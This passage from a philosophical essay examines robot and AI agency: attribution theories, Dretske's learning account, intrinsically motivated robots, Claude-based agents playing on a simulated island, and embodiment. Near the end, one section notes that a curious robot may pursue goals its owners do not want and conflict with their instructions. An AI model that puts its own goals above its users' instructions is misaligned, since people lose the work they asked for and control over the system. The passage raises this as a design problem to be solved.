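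Timaite and Castelle take their definition of agency from linguistic anthropology. It has two parts, flexibility and accountability. Flexibility is the capacity to control behaviour, design it for a purpose and anticipate how others will react. Accountability means that others can praise or blame the agent and ask for its reasons, and that it has rights and duties. Timaite and Castelle apply this definition to six accounts of agents that computer scientists published between 1993 and 1997, including Wooldridge and Jennings's. They find control and design in all six, but accountability only in Cristiano Castelfranchi's, which includes obligations to other agents.

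This supports their complaint that computer scientists neglected accountability. It does not prove that agency is never a property of an individual, because half of their definition describes what a system can do, such as control its own wheels, regardless of who is watching. Accountability does depend on other people, but it is closely related to responsibility, which weak functional agency deliberately leaves out.

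Timaite and Castelle also worry that companies will call their products agents to avoid blame for what the products do. That is a good reason to be suspicious of marketing, but given Köhler's point about police dogs, it is not a good reason to deny that robots have agency of their own.

### Between a tool and a colleague

In *The AI-Stance*, Strasser and Wilby accept that some machines have a minimal kind of agency, and ask how people should understand them as partners. They argue that people who take the design stance underestimate such machines, which act in rational patterns within their own domain. Taking the intentional stance leads people to overestimate them, because it can suggest that a machine is morally responsible. This stance also stops working outside the tasks the machine was designed for.

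Someone who adopts Strasser and Wilby's AI-stance expects a machine to be fully rational in choosing the means to a goal, but to contribute nothing on whether the goal is worth pursuing. A family could let a robot decide in what order to clear toys from the hall, but should not expect it to suggest that the children's game matters more than a tidy hall. Strasser and Wilby therefore regard working with a robot as an asymmetric kind of joint action. It does not meet Bratman's definition of shared action, which also excludes being forced at gunpoint to help make hollandaise sauce.

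They argue that choosing and revising ends would require artificial general intelligence, which in 2023 they thought unlikely in the near future. That forecast now looks much less secure. Their other reason, that a machine's goals come from outside it, does not depend on when more capable machines arrive.

People can adopt the AI-stance by mistake. A family that credited a robot with rational choice for playing a recorded wave would be wrong, because the robot is not choosing any means to an end. Strasser and Wilby advise on how to treat machines that already have some agency, and their advice does not imply that the treatment creates the agency.

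### Saying, supposing and believing

Researchers often assume that people can attribute beliefs to a robot without taking a position on whether it really has them. The usual example is a 1944 experiment by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel, in which people described moving geometric shapes as if the shapes had thoughts and wishes. The philosopher Edoardo Datteri argued in 2025 that attributing beliefs in this neutral way is harder than it seems.

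Datteri asks what must be true for a man called John to have attributed to a robot the belief that something is an apple. John does not have to say so, because he can attribute a belief silently, and he can also say "it thinks this is an apple" without meaning it literally. Nor does he have to behave in any particular way. Datteri concludes that John attributes a belief to the robot if and only if he believes that the robot has it. But anyone who believes this is already committed to the reality of the robot's belief, because it is hard to see how a person could believe something only figuratively.

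John might use the same words for other reasons. He may believe only that the robot's object detector has produced the label "apple", or that, in a story he is making up with a child, the robot thinks the object is an apple. He may also accept the idea just to predict what the robot will do, as people accept a premise for the sake of argument. In Datteri's terms, he is not attributing a belief to the robot in any of these cases.

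The argument depends on Datteri's definition, and he invites others to offer a better one. The usual notion of attributed agency covers conduct as well as judgment, so under that notion Niklas attributed agency to Cozmo by answering its greeting. But Datteri's distinctions are still useful. Oskar may have believed that Cozmo did not want to bump fists, or he may have been joking, pretending or looking for a quick explanation. The recording does not show which, and questionnaires about robots' goals can be ambiguous in the same way.

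### What a mistaken attribution gets wrong

The main objection to the attribution view is that people can be mistaken about agency, which requires a fact for them to be mistaken about. In *Distributed agency in HRI*, Graf, Zarp-Falden and colleagues (2024) hold that agency is socially attributed and not simply present in a thing. Yet they also built a plant-watering robot that looks like a small ship with a captain at the controls, and they call the captain's control an illusion. An onlooker who thinks the captain is steering is wrong about how the robot works, even if every other onlooker agrees.

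Interactionists can reply that people correct such mistakes as they interact, as when the man explains that his wink was a twitch. But a whole group can share a mistake. Snackbot's customers could have treated its remarks as its own for months. If they had then learned about the hidden operator, they would have discovered that they had been wrong from the start.

A better reply is that agency resembles a licence, which exists only because people grant it. Timaite and Castelle write of the "social licensing" of agency and cite California, which has both granted and revoked permission for self-driving cars. Such legal permission does depend on people, since a car does not gain it just by driving well. But a regulator needs grounds for its decision, and an obvious one is what the car can do, which the decision does not change.

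Dennett has the best reply, because he can say that a mistaken attribution leads to bad predictions. On that account, however, observers detect agency in the robot's behaviour rather than create it. People can give a robot a part in a conversation and hold it to account, but treating it as though it had a goal does not give it the ability to pursue one.

### Arriving an hour early

On the evening after the technician copies the habits, the family cannot tell the learning robot from the frozen one. If the family treats both alike, interactionists must say the robots have the same agency, and Clark and Fischer can say the robots depict the same character. The AI-stance suits both robots, since each can choose a way around a chair but neither considers whether joining the family for dinner is worthwhile.

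When dinner moves to eight, the family can use the intentional stance to predict that the learning robot will change its habits as it gathers evidence. They can predict the frozen robot's visits more simply, as they would an alarm clock, by assuming it will come at seven every day. But they still need the intentional stance to predict how it will get past a chair or what it will do when its battery runs low. By Dennett's standard both robots are agents, though the stance explains less of the frozen robot's behavior.

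The family might stop greeting a robot that always arrives an hour early. Or someone might say that it doesn't want to eat with them, as Oskar said of Cozmo, and the robot would seem to have a will of its own even though it can no longer learn. Neither reaction would change what the frozen robot can do.

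## Does learning without supervision give a robot its own goals?

Learning can perhaps give a robot a goal, though treating it as if it had one does not. If a home robot learns for itself that the clatter of plates means dinner, that knowledge seems more its own than if its maker had programmed it in. The philosopher Fred Dretske based a theory of action on this difference.

### How a state's meaning can explain behaviour

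In *Psychological vs. Biological Explanations of Behavior*, Dretske (2004) distinguishes triggering causes from structuring causes. A triggering cause is an event that its effect regularly follows. A structuring cause is whatever makes the triggering cause produce that effect. When a visitor presses a doorbell, the press triggers the ringing, and the electrician's earlier wiring is the structuring cause. For the home robot, the sound of plates triggers a trip to the kitchen, and the structuring cause is whatever linked the two.

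Dretske held that an internal state explains behaviour by what it means only if learning gave the state its control over that behaviour. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, sets out the theory as three conditions that an output must meet to be an action:

- The system has an internal state that correlates with some feature of its environment.
- The system learns to produce the output when it is in that state.
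- It learns this partly because the state correlates with that feature.

A bird that learns to eat red pellets meets all three. Its visual system enters a certain state when red pellets are in view. The bird pecks at various things as it explores, the pellets taste good, and a connection forms between the visual state and pecking. If the visual state had occurred at random, pecking would have brought no food and the connection would not have formed. The link between the state and the pellets therefore helps explain why the bird pecks. On Dretske's account, the state now represents red pellets, and the bird acts on something like a belief.

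A thermostat also has a state that correlates with low temperatures and turns on the heating, but its manufacturer connected that state to the heating. Evolution made a similar connection in the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. Because neither the thermostat nor the plant learned anything, neither of them acts.

### Learned, copied and typed in

We can test the theory by comparing three home robots that go to the kitchen when they hear plates. The learning robot formed this habit over several weeks, because trips that followed the clatter ended among people and most other trips did not. The frozen robot received a copy of the habit. The scripted robot has the same number in the same part of its memory because a programmer guessed that families clatter plates before they eat.

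All three robots set off for dinner when they hear plates clatter. But suppose the family had always eaten from paper plates, and plates clattered only when somebody emptied the dishwasher at midnight. The learning robot would not have learned to expect dinner after the noise, so the technician would have had no such habit to copy into the frozen robot. The scripted robot would still have set off for dinner at midnight. The learning robot behaves as it does because of what the sound indicates in this particular house, while the scripted robot does so because of what a programmer believed about families in general.

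The frozen robot is a harder case for the theory. Read strictly, the theory requires the system itself to learn, so only the learning robot would be acting when it went to the kitchen. Yet both robots have the habit because of the same family's meals. If the theory requires learning so that the facts shape the connection, it is unclear why this must happen in the same machine that uses the connection.

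Daniel Dennett raised a broader objection by asking why the connection must come from learning and not from evolution or design. One answer is that thermostats and plants would otherwise count as agents, but Butlin finds this unsatisfying. He suggests that an agent may also need some independence from what its designers knew, and he accepts Dretske's learning requirement while admitting that it needs a fuller defence. Independence is the more promising reason, since the scripted robot lacks it. Learning lets a state's meaning affect what the robot does without anyone else having to understand that meaning. But the scripted robot may still have a goal, because it can look for another route to the kitchen when a chair blocks the hall.

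Dretske himself wrote in 1993 that genuine artificial intelligence was impossible, because intelligence must be a product of learning and nothing artificial could be a product of learning. Butlin finds this surprising, since Dretske had already discussed learning in artificial neural networks. Even if a robot's makers build its learning procedure, the robot can still acquire states that they did not build.

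### Learning from consequences

Butlin thinks that Dretske's conditions are too easy to meet. His example is AlexNet, a 2012 neural network trained by supervised learning to sort images into 1,000 categories. Some internal pattern comes to correlate with pictures of pandas, and training connects this pattern to the output "panda" because of that correlation. AlexNet therefore meets all three conditions, yet it doesn't seem to pursue anything. It performs a function without being an agent, as a heart does.

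In Butlin's view, AlexNet lacks instrumental behaviour. Behaviour is instrumental when a system produces an output because it contributes to success over a whole series of interactions, for example by making a later reward possible. AlexNet's answer has no effect on which picture comes next. Even if it did, AlexNet could not learn to exploit the effect, because training compares each answer only with the correct answer for that picture.

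Reinforcement learning can produce instrumental behaviour. In one common method, Q-learning, the system estimates how much reward each action will eventually lead to, and corrects the estimate after acting:

*correction = reward now + γ × value of the best next action − old value of this action*

The number γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Suppose a robot receives a reward for bringing someone a cup and nothing for opening the kitchen door. It estimates the value of opening the door at 0.2 and the value of the best action on the other side at 1, and γ is 0.9. The correction is 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.7, so the robot raises its estimate for opening the door. Over many trips, the reward for the cup raises the estimate for opening the door, which in turn raises the estimates for actions in the hall that lead to the door. The robot then opens the door because doing so leads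 to the cup.

Butlin leaves unsupervised learning aside, but his argument implies that it does not by itself create agency. A robot that sorts household sounds into groups needs no teacher, but its sorting does not affect the next sound it hears, so, like AlexNet, it has no opportunity to learn from consequences. A robot that people reward for every cup it delivers, by contrast, can learn to behave instrumentally. Whether a robot learns from the effects of its actions therefore matters more than whether it has a teacher.

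In an earlier experiment, described in *Robots Learn to Recognize Individuals from Imitative Encounters with People and Avatars*, Boucenna, Cohen and colleagues (2016) had the small humanoid Nao adopt random postures while a person copied each one. Nao linked what it saw to what its own joints were doing, and in under two minutes it could copy the person. With a module that detected novelty, it also learned to tell 41 partners apart, identifying between 59% and 81% of test images depending on how the researchers presented them. Nobody gave Nao labels, although the people in effect supplied them by copying its postures. Nao learned to recognize its partners, but this gave it no preference for meeting one over another.

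### Rewarding better predictions

Intrinsic motivation gives a robot preferences among activities. A robot rewarded for learning progress favours the activity in which its prediction error is falling fastest. Suppose it can look at a blank wall, listen to radio static, push a ball or stack cups. Its error stays at 0 for the wall and at 10 for the static, which has no pattern to learn. Its error has fallen from 9 to 6 for the ball and from 10 to 9 for the cups. The robot pushes the ball, because the drop of 3 is the largest, and moves on to the cups when its predictions about the ball stop improving. It would keep listening to the static if it were rewarded for prediction error alone, or looking at the wall if it were rewarded for accuracy alone.

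Pierre-Yves Oudeyer, Frédéric Kaplan and Verena Hafner tested this idea in 2007 with AIBO, Sony's robot dog, on a baby's play mat with toys. AIBO moved from activities that were easy to learn to harder ones. Nobody had set this order in advance; it came from the robot's own record of its prediction errors. But the researchers had chosen which movements it could try and which sensor readings it would predict.

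### Predictive information

Another measure of what is worth exploring is predictive information, the mutual information between a robot's past and future sensor states. Mutual information is the amount that knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Scheunemann, Salge and colleagues (2021), in *Human Perception of Intrinsically Motivated Autonomy in Human-Robot Interaction*, give the formula:

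*I = H(future) − H(future | past)*

*H(future)* is the uncertainty about the next sensor state, and *H(future | past)* is the uncertainty that remains once the past is known. Measured in bits, the uncertainty among four equally likely states is 2, since two yes-or-no questions are enough to identify one of them. Four simple sensors show how the measure behaves:

| Sensor | H(future) | H(future given past) | Predictive information |
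|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives the same reading | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Gives four equally likely readings in random order | 2 bits | 2 bits | 0 bits |
| Gives four equally likely readings, and each leaves two equally likely successors | 2 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Gives four equally likely readings, and each fixes the next | 2 bits | 0 bits | 2 bits |

A compass on a motionless robot behaves like the constant sensor. If the robot spins at random, the compass readings vary, but past readings do not help predict the next. If it turns steadily from north to east to south to west, each reading determines the next, and predictive information reaches 2 bits. To increase predictive information, a robot must therefore make its sensor readings both varied and predictable.

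Scheunemann and colleagues applied an approximation of this measure to a ball-shaped toy robot. One small neural network turned sensor readings into motor commands, another predicted the next readings, and the robot kept adjusting both. The procedure is the same whatever a sensor measures. With a rotation sensor, the robot would try spinning in both directions at different speeds. If it also had an accelerometer, it would explore how spinning relates to rolling along the floor.

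They acknowledge that this procedure alone does not lead a robot to walk or to serve anyone. It also looks back only two time steps, so it has no obvious way to credit an action for what that action makes possible a minute later. By Butlin's standard, it is therefore a weaker source of goals than a learning-progress reward combined with Q-learning.

The word "intrinsic" can also mislead, because it describes how engineers compute the learning signal and leaves open whose goal it is. Scheunemann and colleagues adopt a definition by Oudeyer and Kaplan, under which a motivation is intrinsic if it depends on comparing information from the sensors, whatever that information is about. A drive to keep the battery charged would not qualify, because it depends on a particular signal measuring energy. Yet on the living-system view, a need for energy is a much better candidate for a robot's own goal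 than a liking for predictable variety.

### Fourteen days of handshakes

Researchers in Osaka applied intrinsic motivation to the humanoid social robot Pepper in *Intrinsically motivated reinforcement learning for human-robot interaction in the real-world* (Qureshi, Nakamura and colleagues, 2018). They used 13,938 interactions that Pepper had gathered over 14 days in places such as a cafeteria and a reception area. Pepper could wait, look at someone, wave or offer its hand. One neural network predicted whether a handshake, a smile or eye contact would follow each action. Another used Q-learning to choose the action, and received a reward of 1 if all three predictions were correct, −0.1 if all three were wrong and 0 otherwise.

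The trained robot earned 66 points over 600 steps in a public place, compared with 17 for a robot that acted at random. It learned to wait when people walked away, wave at people some distance off and offer its hand to people who stood facing it. About 51% of its offers led to a handshake, compared with 48% for a version rewarded directly for handshakes and 17% for the random one. Three volunteers also judged its choices in recorded scenes. It scored 0.97 for agreement with them on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.95 for the version with the direct reward and 0.24 for random choice. The volunteers saw the robot's choice before giving their own opinion, which may have made them more inclined to agree. The experiment is good evidence that a robot can learn to greet people without a reward for greeting them, but weak evidence that it does so better than a robot with a direct reward.

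The researchers supplied Pepper's learning algorithm and also did much to shape its goals. They chose the three events because they considered them signs of a good interaction. They tried several reward schemes, and the one with the −0.1 penalty produced the most socially acceptable behaviour. Harsher penalties made Pepper less likely to wave or offer its hand, because both actions make people's reactions harder to predict. Pepper learned for itself when to wave, but the researchers had adjusted the rewards behind its curiosity until it behaved as they wanted.

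### Learning after delivery

Eight years later, most humanoids still do not learn in use. Nguyen, Raha and colleagues (2026) report in *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* that developers typically train a robot's control system in advance and freeze it before deployment.

Nguyen and colleagues survey attempts to change this. They count an update as "self-evolution" only if it comes from the robot's experience, lasts, and involves some exploration, reflection or reconfiguration that the robot itself initiates. The learning robot easily meets the first two conditions. It meets the third only if it sometimes looks for evidence, for example by visiting the kitchen at an unusual hour to see whether anyone is there. Nguyen and colleagues also find that developers increasingly add small, reversible modules instead of changing the main model.

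Other researchers let robots practise before they receive any tasks. In June 2026 Zhang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Playful Agentic Robot Learning*, introduced a system in which language models propose tasks for a robot arm, write programs to carry them out, check the results and save successful programs as skills. The system chooses among the proposed tasks by a score, which for a task involving one object and one skill is:

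*score = 1/√(N + 1) × 4r(1 − r)*

*N* is the number of times the robot has tried that skill on that object, and *r* is a cautious estimate of the skill's success rate. Suppose the robot has never tried to open a certain drawer, and opening things works 90% of the time. The score is 1 × 0.36 = 0.36. If it has pushed a bowl three times and pushing works half the time, the score is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, so the robot practises pushing the bowl. The formula gives higher scores to tasks that are fairly new and neither too easy nor too hard.

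After 50 rounds of such play in simulation, the system succeeded in 44.3% of new tasks, compared with 38.3% after practising randomly chosen tasks and 36.3% with no practice. Zhang and colleagues also gave the skills to a simpler system that controlled a physical robot, which succeeded in 31 of 80 attempts with them and 24 without. That difference is too small to establish much, but the simulated results support the claim that choosing what to practise helps. The robot's part in the choice was limited, since the researchers told the language model to be exploratory and wrote the formula that made the final selection. During the tests, people set the tasks and the skill library no longer changed.

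### Thirteen agents on an island

In *Is this machine playing?* (October 2026), Cloos, Norelli and colleagues also removed the formula. They gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, control of a simulated body on a small island. Thirteen copies of the resulting agent, called Eko, each spent 30 hours there alone with no assigned task, score or reward.

The island had platforms of different heights, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. Eko received a text description of every object's position and shape, and could move, jump, stop, and pick up, place and throw things. Every hour the researchers reset the island and cleared the working context, keeping only Eko's own files, which included a diary of events and a file of knowledge and techniques. The underlying model, Claude Opus 4.7, never changed, so anything Eko learned had to be in those files.

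The agents started under identical conditions but soon began doing different things. They built towers, climbed, tested how thrown objects move, and used the ring for basketball and the cubes as bowling pins. Eight reached the top of the Spire, the highest point on the island. One never climbed any platform and spent most of its time laying out pictures on the ground. At the start of each session it looked through a list of earlier pictures and chose a subject that wasn't on it, such as a butterfly, an anchor or a sailboat. Another agent checked its record of 50 juggling catches, found that the cube had barely left its hands, cancelled the record and tried again under stricter rules.

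Cloos and colleagues argue that this behaviour shows four signs of play: rules the agents invented, repetition with variation, make-believe, and goals they pursued for their own sake and without strong commitment. They limit this argument to behaviour and leave open whether Eko enjoys anything. Their tests of learning are more informative, because an agent that merely described itself as learning would not improve.

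They gave the 13 experienced agents four tasks, with an hour for each, and compared them with 13 new agents:

- **Building towers five blocks high.** The twelve cubes were enough for only two towers. Eight experienced agents built more than two, compared with two new agents, because a hard throw of the rock creates extra cubes and nearly all the experienced agents had discovered this.
- **Moving objects onto the Spire.** The experienced agents moved 10.3 objects on average, and the new agents 3.5.
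- **Throwing a block onto the Spire without climbing.** Three experienced agents failed, compared with more than half of the new ones.
- **Building the tallest single tower.** The groups did about equally well, and two experienced agents did worse than every new agent.

The researchers then deleted specific information from three agents' files and ran each task five more times. When they removed every mention of making cubes with the rock from one agent's files, its average number of five-block towers fell from six to two, while its results on the other tasks did not change. Another agent had recorded that it could not reliably stack blocks by placing them and should throw them instead. This was false, and the agent built taller towers after the researchers deleted it. A third agent had noted that blocks fly higher if it throws them while jumping. Without that note, it took 19 minutes instead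 of one to land a block on the Spire, although it moved more objects there by carrying them.

These deletions come close to a direct test of Dretske's idea. Each note affected the task to which its content was relevant, and a false note misled the agent in the way its content would predict. The note about jumping is especially useful evidence because the researchers did not know the technique was possible. An AI coding tool had added the relevant physics when it wrote the simulation, and six agents discovered the technique. Their knowledge of it cannot have come from the researchers' beliefs, so it has the independence that the scripted robot's rule about plates lacks.

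### The instruction to be curious

The deletions show that Eko acquired techniques, but it is harder to establish whether Eko chose its own goals. In the main experiment, each agent began with a file describing its character. Eko's file included the sentences "You are naturally curious. You get bored easily" and said that Eko loved exploring and learning. Nobody told Eko to go bowling, but the researchers had given it a character that would be expected to look for things to do over 30 hours. The agents in these runs chose particular activities to serve a general motive that people had given them.

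To check how much the file mattered, Cloos and colleagues ran five agents without it and with a much shorter system prompt. They saw no clear difference in the range of activities. With only five runs, they could easily have missed a moderate effect, but the description of Eko's character probably did not produce most of the variety. Five agents based on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and five based on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 received the file but took up far fewer activities, so the underlying model seems to have mattered more than the instruction.

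Even the runs without the file included other prompting. The memory templates still contained instructions to record techniques and to note what would confirm or refute a hypothesis, which may have encouraged the agent to experiment. The underlying model also often ended its turn and waited for a person to reply, and each time it received an automatic request not to stop and to "continue doing whatever you want to do". This request didn't specify an activity, but it still prompted the agent to find one. Without it, many sessions would probably have ended early, so the experiment gives little support to the claim that Eko would keep setting itself goals if left entirely alone.

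Removing the character file could not remove what the model had learned in training either. Bowling, sundials and the constellation Orion all come from human culture and appear often in the kind of writing the model was trained on. Cloos and colleagues reply that memorised examples cannot fully explain how the agents behaved on an unfamiliar island and improved with experience. Their reply is convincing for the techniques but less so for the goals, since an agent can discover a new way of throwing while taking the idea of basketball from its training. Still, people also take most of their games from others. The agent that drew a butterfly because its list had no butterfly had a reason that came from its own history, and no person chose the goal for it.

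### The designer's choice of learning rule

Even someone who accepts all this can object that the goals belong to the designers, because they chose the robot's learning rule. Scheunemann and colleagues raise this objection to their own method. They say that the motivation is, strictly speaking, extrinsic because people install models of intrinsic motivation in robots, and that they use "intrinsic" only in its technical sense.

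The usual reply is that a child who builds a tower of blocks has a goal of her own, even though the rules by which people learn came from evolution. This resembles the objection to Hakli and Mäkelä's argument about compelled values.

A goal does not always belong to whoever deliberately selected for it. Critics can point out that designers, unlike evolution, have purposes. Qureshi and colleagues preferred the reward that made Pepper's manners acceptable, and Zhang and colleagues wrote their formula so that the robot would do better at later tasks. But dog breeders had a purpose too. They selected retrievers for their eagerness to fetch because hunters wanted dead birds brought back. A retriever that chases a stick still wants the stick, even though its breeders do not. Someone who holds the living-system view will answer that a dog, unlike a robot, maintains itself. That is a different objection,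 because it would apply equally to a robot whose learning rule had come about by accident.

Critics might instead require the robot to choose its own learning rule. Nguyen and colleagues describe a design that partly meets this requirement, in which a slower process adjusts how the robot updates itself. But that process also follows a rule, and a robot that could change that rule would need another rule for doing so. The series must end in a rule that the robot did not choose. The same is true of people, so no agent could fully meet the requirement.

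The objection is stronger when it concerns how much the rule leaves open. A reward for smiles specifies what the robot should bring about, so the robot finds only the means. A reward for learning progress does not specify an object, so the robot's body, surroundings and past errors determine whether it pursues balls or cups. The character file left even more open. Learning without supervision can therefore give a robot particular goals that nobody selected for it, and these are its own in a modest but real sense. It does not give the robot the general standard it uses to select them. Such learning is also not necessary for having a goal, since List and Pettit's table robot keeps bottles upright without learning anything.

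### Keeping a curious robot useful

A robot that chooses its own goals may choose ones its owners do not want. Cloos and colleagues warn that self-directed play can conflict with following instructions, and that a robot in a factory should not improvise. *From Language to Drives* (Cerdas-Vargas, Romero and Duro, October 2026) proposes a way to include people's purposes among a robot's motives without giving up open-ended learning.

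Their robot has needs built in by its designers, including curiosity, and missions that come from its users. A user might say "Arrange the pieces on top of each other". A language model asks questions until the user confirms that the robot should stack the cylinders in the middle of the table, with the largest at the bottom. A second model divides this purpose into missions and gives each a weight. A third writes a formula, called a drive, for each mission. The drive's value is zero when the mission is complete and rises as the robot gets further from completing it. The robot then learns for itself which intermediate goals and skills will reduce its drives.

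Cerdas-Vargas and colleagues tested the system with 45 vague requests for three tasks, and report that it produced valid missions and behaviour in simulation and on a physical robot. The tasks were short and had clear end states. A request such as "keep my father company" would be much harder to turn into a formula. The design limits how far the robot directs itself. While a mission is incomplete, the mission's drive competes with the robot's curiosity, and the weight on the mission determines how often the robot leaves the ball and returns to the cylinders.

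## What does a body add to agency?

Eko's body existed only in a simulation, yet Eko learned how to throw blocks by throwing them. It is therefore not obvious what a physical robot has, as an agent, that software lacks. People who say that a body matters may mean any of three things:

- A body is necessary for agency, so no program without one is an agent.
- A body makes agency easier to acquire, because a system that moves about gets information that it would struggle to get in any other way.
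- A body only makes agency easier to see. Software can have just as much of it, but nobody sees software steer round a chair.

The claim that a body helps a robot acquire agency and the claim that agency requires a body need separate evidence. If robots learn quickly by moving, for example, then a body helps them acquire agency, but a program that never moves could still be an agent.

### Whether an agent needs a body

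In *An Eye for an 'I'*, Miller (2025) argues that agency requires a body because an agent must be able to sense and change the world it inhabits. Agents choose actions based on what they expect to happen, and they can't test their expectations about a world without contact with it. A home robot without its camera and wheels might still calculate routes to the kitchen, but its calculations would have no effect on anything.

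Miller is right about a system that is cut off from everything, but a program can be in contact with a world that isn't physical. Miller accepts that something can be a low-level agent in a limited world, such as a simple game. A program that reads and edits files also senses its surroundings and changes them. The argument therefore shows that an agent needs some means of sensing and acting, of which a physical body is only one.

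Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, similarly argue that intelligence requires grounding, a connection between a system's symbols and what they stand for, but not a body. A body provides grounding, but they think a language model acting in a digital environment could have it too. They rely on a thought experiment, which can't establish that such a system would work in practice.

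The dispute also depends on what counts as a body. *Embodied AI Agents* counts on-screen avatars as embodied but excludes web-only agents with no visual form. A body in that sense may be little more than a moving picture, which would not help a system perceive or learn.

The living-system view excludes ordinary robots despite their bodies, because they don't have to act to keep themselves going. *Synthetic Linguistic Agency* (2026), which builds on an enactive account of language, classifies robots that perform physical tasks as embodied but not precarious. Defenders of the living-system view therefore can't use it to rank a home robot above a chatbot.

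### Language models in charge of robots

Language models are a useful comparison because they can do so much without a body. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, test models such as ChatGPT against the three conditions of the 2009 definition:

- Individuality: a model neither produces nor sustains itself, and answering a question leaves no trace in it. It is even hard to say what the individual would be. It could be the text, the network that processes the text, or the hardware, which works in the same way whatever it computes.
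- Normativity: the model generates no goals or norms of its own.
- Interactional asymmetry: the model partly fails this condition, because one prompt sets it going and the next one steers it.

They compare a bare language model to Leonard, the man in the film *Memento* who can't form new memories and relies on notes and photographs to pursue his plans. Developers can give a model something like Leonard's notes by connecting it to memory files, planning routines and tools. Eko's diary served this purpose and didn't require a physical body.

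A language model in charge of a home robot would come closer to meeting the asymmetry condition, because the robot could keep sensing and acting without waiting for a prompt, though a program that keeps prompting itself can do this too. Individuality would remain a problem, because a single model on a distant server could control a hundred robots, and it would be unclear whether this made one agent or a hundred. The body would not help with normativity, since people would still decide what counted as success. Barandiaran and Almendros expect robot bodies to improve these models' skills significantly, but say the models still lack a "living and lived body".

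On the functional view, it matters how engineers connect the model to the robot. In the simplest arrangement, the model writes a plan and other software carries it out. The combined system can pursue a goal as conditions in a house change, but the model's parameters don't change. Vision-language-action models, such as OpenVLA and pi-0, are connected more closely to the robot because developers train them on recorded robot movements together with images and instructions. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) calls this a real advance, since the training data link sensing to movement and the models no longer depend on text alone.

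A body gives a language model more to do and more to learn from. But on the functional view, a program that pursues goals and adapts is already an agent without a body. If developers fix the model's parameters and provide no lasting memory, the robot resembles the frozen robot, whatever body it has.

### How moving helps a robot learn

When the picture from a robot's camera shifts to the left, either the robot has turned right or the things in front of it have moved left. The robot can't tell which from the picture alone. *The Sensation Modulating Network* (2026) calls this the reafference problem, after a principle that von Holst and Mittelstaedt named in 1950. Reafference is the change in sensation that a system's own movement causes.

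*Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI* (2026) explains how animals deal with it. When the brain sends a command to the muscles, it also sends a copy of the command, or a prediction of its effects, to the sensory systems. These can then cancel out whatever the animal's own movement should produce. A robot can do the same subtraction:

*change caused by the world = change sensed − change predicted from the robot's own command*

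Suppose the robot turns its head 30 degrees to the right and predicts that everything in view will shift 30 degrees to the left. The table shifts by 30 degrees, as predicted, but the cat shifts by 42, so the cat itself has moved by 12 degrees. The robot can learn to make these predictions through self-supervised learning alone.

The best argument that a body makes agency easier to acquire is that it helps a system find out which changes depend on its own actions. A system has to find this out to regulate its behaviour towards a goal. For example, a robot that can't distinguish a door it has pushed from one that a draught has blown open will have trouble learning when to push. A program could also keep track of which files it has changed and which have changed without it, but a body provides far more evidence because a single movement affects the camera, the joints and the skin at once.

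Touch is especially informative. Kuniyoshi (2019), in *Fusing autonomy and sociality via embodied emergence and development of behaviour*, describes "double touch", in which a fetus touching its own leg receives signals from both the hand and the leg. Touching the wall of the womb produces a signal only from the hand. He suggests this difference helps the fetus form a representation of its own body. After birth, other people's touch produces sensations that the baby's own movements don't predict, and he thinks these may help the baby distinguish itself from others. This account is a hypothesis, though his group has built a simulated fetus whose model brain learned a map of its body from its own movements.

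### Baby Sophia finds its hands

Zarifis, Chalkiadakis and colleagues (2025), in *Baby Sophia*, used self-touch to train a simulated infant with 17,175 touch sensors, which they grouped into body regions. They didn't show it which movements to make. It received 5 points the first time it ever touched a part of its body and 1 point for the first touch in each later episode. Further touches in the same episode earned:

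*reward = 0.5 × (2 / (1 + e^(0.5(n − 10))) − 1)*

Here *n* is the number of times the infant has touched that part in the episode. The reward starts near 0.5, falls to zero at the tenth touch and approaches −0.5, so the infant does better by moving to another part. It also earns bonuses for reaching a part with a new hand, for variety and for using both hands about equally.

After 8 million steps of training, Baby Sophia could touch 32 of 34 body parts. It began every episode in the same posture for the first half of training and in random postures for the second half. Training with only the fixed posture led to 26 parts touched, and training with only random postures led to 24.

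To learn what its hands looked like, Baby Sophia made 10,000 random movements while its software tracked moving shapes in view. The software classified a shape as a hand if the shape's path correlated strongly enough with readings from Baby Sophia's joints. Baby Sophia then learned to keep its left hand in view of both eyes over 98% of the time, but one eye never saw its right hand and the other saw it only 4.4% of the time.

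Nobody labelled the hands, so the experiment is good evidence that a moving body supplies information about what belongs to it. It is weaker evidence that Baby Sophia acquired goals of its own. Zarifis and colleagues say that curiosity alone drove the learning, but they designed the training stages and the rewards. In the second task, they gave 2 points whenever both eyes saw both hands, which looks more like an assigned target than curiosity. Most physical robots also couldn't repeat the self-touch exercise. Prescott, Vogeley and Wykowska (2024) point out in *Understanding the Sense of Self through Robotics* that few robots have artificial skin over their bodies, and that research on sensing a robot's internal condition is largely lacking.

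### A humanoid picks itself out

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Proprioceptive-visual correspondence enables self-other distinction in humanoid robots*, tested whether a physical robot could be distinguished from a person by matching movement with vision. A camera stood about two metres in front of a Unitree G1 humanoid while a person moved nearby. A neural network received the outlines of both bodies, the robot's 29 joint angles and the direction it was facing. The network had to identify the robot's outline without labels showing which one was correct.

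The network could learn which outline was the robot's because the robot's joint angles at any moment matched its outline at that moment, but usually matched neither outline from another time. Training rewarded the network for connecting joint angles with the outlines from the same moment and not with those from other moments. Because the robot's outline varied with its joints and the person's didn't, the network came to rely on the robot's. It then identified the robot's outline correctly in 99.69% of new images. In a simulation with two robots that looked identical, it was correct in 99.50%.

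With the person in view, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 43% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 63%, where guessing would score 50%, although they received the same scene and joint angles. The comparison is uneven because neither model had any practice with this robot. It suggests that general knowledge of images and language isn't enough, but a program without a body might well learn the task from the robot's recordings, since Chen and colleagues' own network learned from recordings.

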